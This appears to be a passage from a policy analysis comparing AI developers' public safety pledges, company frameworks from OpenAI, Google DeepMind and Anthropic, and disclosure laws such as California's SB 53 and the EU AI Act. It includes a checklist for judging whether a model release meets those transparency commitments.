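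The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, did the same thing a year later with Grok 4.5. It launched the model on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). The next day, the newsletter *Model Drop* noted that Grok 4.5 had no model card, although the company had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1.

SpaceXAI later published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, and describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's strengths and limitations to show where it is most useful. The card also warns against using the model for high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and law without human oversight. This fits the short list of capabilities, limitations and uses that the company affirmed in Seoul. But the emphasis had changed since April, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) set out to assess malicious use, loss of control and help with weapons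 and cyberattacks. The results of those assessments matter most for paragraph VII.

### How to check a release

1. **Scope.** Find out which pledges the company signed and, for the White House pledge, which scope clause applies. Compare the model with the best ones available on its release date, using the company's own benchmark table if there is one. If the company says that the model is out of scope, work out which reading of the clause its argument needs.

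2. **Date.** Record the first day on which ordinary members of the public could use the model, whatever the company called the release. Then record when each version of the report appeared and save a copy, since companies revise these documents. A delay alone does not break either pledge, but it may break a promise in the company's own framework or a legal deadline.

3. **Contents.** For the White House pledge, look for capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial test results, and red-teaming procedures. For Seoul, look for how the model compares with the thresholds in the company's framework. Count a test as reported only if the company gives its result, and check that the result belongs to the version it released.

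4. **Exceptions.** For each gap, see whether the company admits to withholding something and gives a reason. Then check that the pledge in question allows that reason: commercial secrecy can be a defence under paragraph VII, but not under commitment 6. If there is no explanation, record the result as undisclosed and do not assume that the company skipped the test.

5. **Outside involvement.** Look for who tested the model, what they tested, and whether they had access before the public did. A clear statement that no outsiders took part satisfies paragraph VIII. If the documents are silent, ask the company and keep a record of its answer, including a refusal to give one.

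## Later framework versions and disclosure laws compared with the pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic now promise to publish their reasons for releasing a model, which they did not promise in 2023. California has legally required some disclosure since January 2026, with a deadline and fines. But the new frameworks and laws deal mostly with catastrophes, so the White House pledge is still the main commitment to report a model's ordinary limitations and biases.

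### OpenAI's second framework

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI replaced the implied promise of a Scorecard with an explicit promise to publish information about "major deployments". This information includes the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each area it tracks, its reasons for deploying, and any other decisive context. If a model crosses the "High" threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards it has put in place.

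This fits paragraph VII of the Seoul text well, but OpenAI does not define "major". It could therefore defend a missing report by saying that the deployment was not major, much as it defended GPT-4.1's missing system card. The framework covers more than its publication promise does, including some agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI also narrowed what it tracks to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved persuasion out of the framework and made nuclear and radiological risks a research topic, so it no longer promises to publish evaluations of these risks. It gave reasons, as the Seoul text requires for a change of approach, arguing that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

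OpenAI's commitment to outside evaluation became weaker in version 2. The beta committed the company to having independent third parties audit its evaluations. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". If it never decides that deeper testing is warranted, it can keep this commitment without using outside evaluators.

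OpenAI has sometimes disclosed more than the framework requires. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, its highest level, in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Neither pledge calls for a public warning about an unreleased model.

OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The revised rules were therefore not yet public when the warning came that a model might have reached that level.

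### Google DeepMind's terms and its practice

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a severe-risk threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This provision would never apply if Google judged its safeguards adequate. The disclosure section includes no commitment to give the public a report on any model.

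In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the new version's tighter security and earlier risk thresholds but found external accountability still limited. Google may involve outsiders "as needed" but does not specify when, in what role, or with what information. The reviewer also noted that this was the only version Google had published without a press release.

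The most useful change for outsiders is that Google's glossary now counts any release outside the company as an external deployment and reserves the "low-risk" label for small, private releases to particular groups. Google promises to assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk deployments. Under these definitions, Google could not treat something like the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as too limited to count. British lawmakers had written to Google asking it to define deployment, but the framework does not link the definition to their letter.

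The glossary also changes the comparison that decides which models are in scope, defining a frontier model as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". This definition is closer to the September 2023 White House clause than to the Seoul definition, and it prevents Google from excluding its best model on the grounds that a rival has a better one.

Google discloses much more than its framework promises. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards, assessments against the framework's thresholds, and independent external testing, including a separate part on outside tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported only internal results on those risks. But Google could drop this practice more easily than a written promise, and someone reading only the framework would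 not know to expect such a report for the next model.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0. It also turned several of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and put many of its own plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

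Anthropic's argument is that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In exchange for the looser promises, it offers more information. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones. In version 3.4, the current policy, Anthropic promises that each report will include:

- test results and the safeguards in place
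- the risk that remains for each threat after those safeguards
- whether, and why, the benefits justify the risk
- cases where the company departed from safeguards it had described earlier
- Roadmap goals it failed to meet

If Anthropic defends a decision partly by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it also has to explain that comparison. No other framework compared here commits a company to sharing so much of its reasoning with the public, and the White House pledge includes no commitment to disclose any of it.

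Some disclosure terms became weaker. In 2024, Anthropic promised summaries of its capability and safeguards reports whenever it deployed a model it had tested comprehensively. Now it promises an analysis at launch only if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic can leave other models to the next Risk Report, which may omit models deployed up to 30 days before publication. A model released on 2 March could therefore be left out of a report published on 31 March and not be covered until the next one at the end of September. Anthropic's system cards can provide information in the meantime, but the policy no longer promises one for each significant model.

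Anthropic also no longer promises periodic information about internal reports that it broke its own policy. Under version 3.4, it will notify its board of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" notify the public. It has also dropped its 2024 promise to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protection.

Small edits to a framework can change which internal models a developer reports on. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, a Risk Report covered an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Version 3.4 counts only risks from automated research or from a model acting against its developers' wishes, and these must significantly exceed the risks in an earlier report. A Risk Report might now leave out an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but no more dangerous in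 those two respects.

Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons to redact a Risk Report, but the list is open-ended, which makes it looser than the balancing test in paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to disclose the existence of every redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. Neither pledge requires these disclosures, which help readers tell withheld results from tests that never took place.

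An outside reviewer would see a nearly complete report and publish a judgement on its reasoning and redactions, including whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against society's interest in transparency. This is close to the test in paragraph VII, except that someone outside the company applies it. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential details.

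The review is mandatory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help build new biological weapons would not require a review on those grounds. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, but that review may be private.

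Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their view of the rewrite was rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

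I think Williams and Freund are right that the reports are valuable, but trading firm commitments for them makes compliance harder to check. An outsider could at least try to catch Anthropic deploying a model without the safeguards it had promised, but it is much harder to catch a company breaking a goal it never firmly committed to. Williams and Freund also noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped nuclear and radiological risks without an explanation in the text, although companies promised in Seoul to give reasons for changes of approach.

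| Question | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company publish? | Scope of testing, capability evaluations, reasons for deployment, and safeguards for "High" models | No model report promised in its disclosure section | Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| For which models? | "Major deployments" | Government notice only, for models with unmitigated severe risk | All public models and some internal ones |
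| By when? | No date | No date | Every three to six months, or at launch for a significantly more capable model |
| What may it withhold? | Whatever it finds necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property | Proprietary and sensitive information | An open-ended list, but it discloses each redaction |
| Who else does it tell? | Outside evaluators, if it decides a deployment warrants them | Government authorities, in rare cases | Its board, the Trust, at least 200 employees and sometimes outside reviewers |

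### California's deadline

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before or when it deploys such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A model card can serve as this report. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

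SB 53's deadline is its biggest improvement on the pledges. If the law had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google could not have defended a 22-day wait by pointing to the lack of a deadline. It might still have argued that the release was "experimental", because the law does not count giving a model to third parties mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. That argument would have been hard to make about a model open to the general public.

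Grok 4.5's missing model card in July 2026 did not breach any deadline in the Seoul commitments. It could violate California's SB 53 if the model was above the computing threshold and the company had not published the required information elsewhere. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

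SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules have a weakness, because large developers need only publish summaries of their assessments and can leave out an unfavorable result without redacting anything. However, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

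Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, normally every three months. This goes further than the White House pledge, but the public cannot read the summaries.

### How the law changed OpenAI's terms

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach. In the new framework, OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". The 2025 framework does not specify a time for publishing them. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes to the new framework, with justifications, within 30 days, the limit set by SB 53.

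Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the new document, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier, so regulation seems to have led it to cover a related subject again. The improvement is limited because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. Reports may therefore include a section on manipulation with few results.

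The document is no firmer than the voluntary framework on the use of outside experts. OpenAI "may" seek input from experts and independent evaluators. SB 53 requires a large developer to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not to hire any. Paragraph VIII has the same gap.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires more reporting than SB 53, but much of it goes to officials. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. CIO Dive describes the code as requiring technical documentation for EU officials to review. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10 septillion operations.

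The public gets less information than regulators do. Signatories to the Code commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can skip the summary for a model at least as safe as one they have already assessed, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore give regulators a thorough report and publish very little while complying fully with the Code.

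The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, a far stronger incentive than California's $1 million maximum.

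New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor the two pledges require such audits.

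| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 100 septillion training operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10 septillion training operations | $500 million in revenue, for frontier developers |
| What the public gets | A report on each new model and, from large developers, a framework and risk summaries | Summaries, where necessary to manage systemic risk | A safety framework |
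| Deadline for a public model report | At or before deployment | None in the Code's publication measure | Not covered in The Paypers' summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million for a first violation |

### What remains only in the pledges

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that rejects qualified job applicants because of their names could harm many people without coming close to those thresholds. The White House pledge is still the clearest promise to tell the public about such a problem, and about ordinary limitations. A company's transparency report could comply with SB 53 without mentioning that its model invents legal citations. The EU requires developers to explain capabilities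 and limitations to businesses that build on their models, but that information need not be public.

The pledges can also apply to companies below the legal thresholds. Suppose a White House signatory from the September 2023 group has $200 million in revenue and releases its best model yet, which took 30 septillion operations to train. SB 53 would not apply because the model took too little computation to train. The EU would presume systemic risk if the company offered the model there, but might not require a public report. Under the White House pledge, the company would still be committed to publishing a full report covering bias, limitations and adversarial tests. Even a large company like Adobe would fall under SB 53 only if it trained a model above the computing threshold.

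### Has the White House pledge expired?

The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company that wanted to end its pledge could now reasonably argue that this has happened. California's SB 53 requires public reports on new models, the EU regulates the same developers, and the clause does not require the regulations to be American or federal. Although SB 53 is a state law, anyone in the world can read a report that a company posts on its website to comply with it.

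The difference in subject matter is a bigger problem for the argument that the White House pledge has expired. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires may include adversarial tests, but the law does not cover substantially the same issues as the pledge because it leaves out fairness and bias. The case for expiry is even weaker if all eight commitments have to lapse together.

There is also no comprehensive federal law, which is probably the kind of law the White House had in mind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) found that none of the three main proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. On balance, the pledge has not expired. A company that disagrees should say so openly and name the law it thinks has replaced the pledge.

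Federal legislation could change this. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Such a law would remove the objection about jurisdiction but might still leave out bias, depending on its final wording. It might also take years to produce useful reports. The institute warned that the comparable transparency reports and third-party audits in the proposal depend on methods that do not yet exist.

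### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

The US government's newest testing arrangement gives the public less information than either pledge. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order also classifies the process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities.

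Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a meeting about the text on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Three months later, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

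A reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret is that companies could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That argument does not apply to who takes part, which models qualify, or what happens when a model does badly. Taking part may help a company keep its Seoul promises to consider outside evaluations and share sensitive details with its home government. But under paragraph VIII, the company still has to explain publicly how governments are involved in assessing its models. The framework's expected confidentiality rules could make that awkward, though a company could at least confirm that the government had tested a model before release.

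International reporting has been more open. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a public filing in which OpenAI describes how it assesses risks before deployment. The filing covers general methods, so it cannot replace a report on a particular model.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its list of signatories is public, but it contains little that an outsider could enforce. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but agreed no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. The older Seoul text is more demanding on disclosure because of its paragraph VII.

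The Joint Commitment of September 2026 relies on outside auditors, who may find problems that a company missed or preferred not to mention. The public benefits directly only if somebody publishes the findings, and OpenAI has begun to address this with a pilot. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with protocols on conflicts of interest and publication. This answers paragraph VIII much better than Google's early reference to unnamed testers did, and readers can now look for what each of the four publishes.
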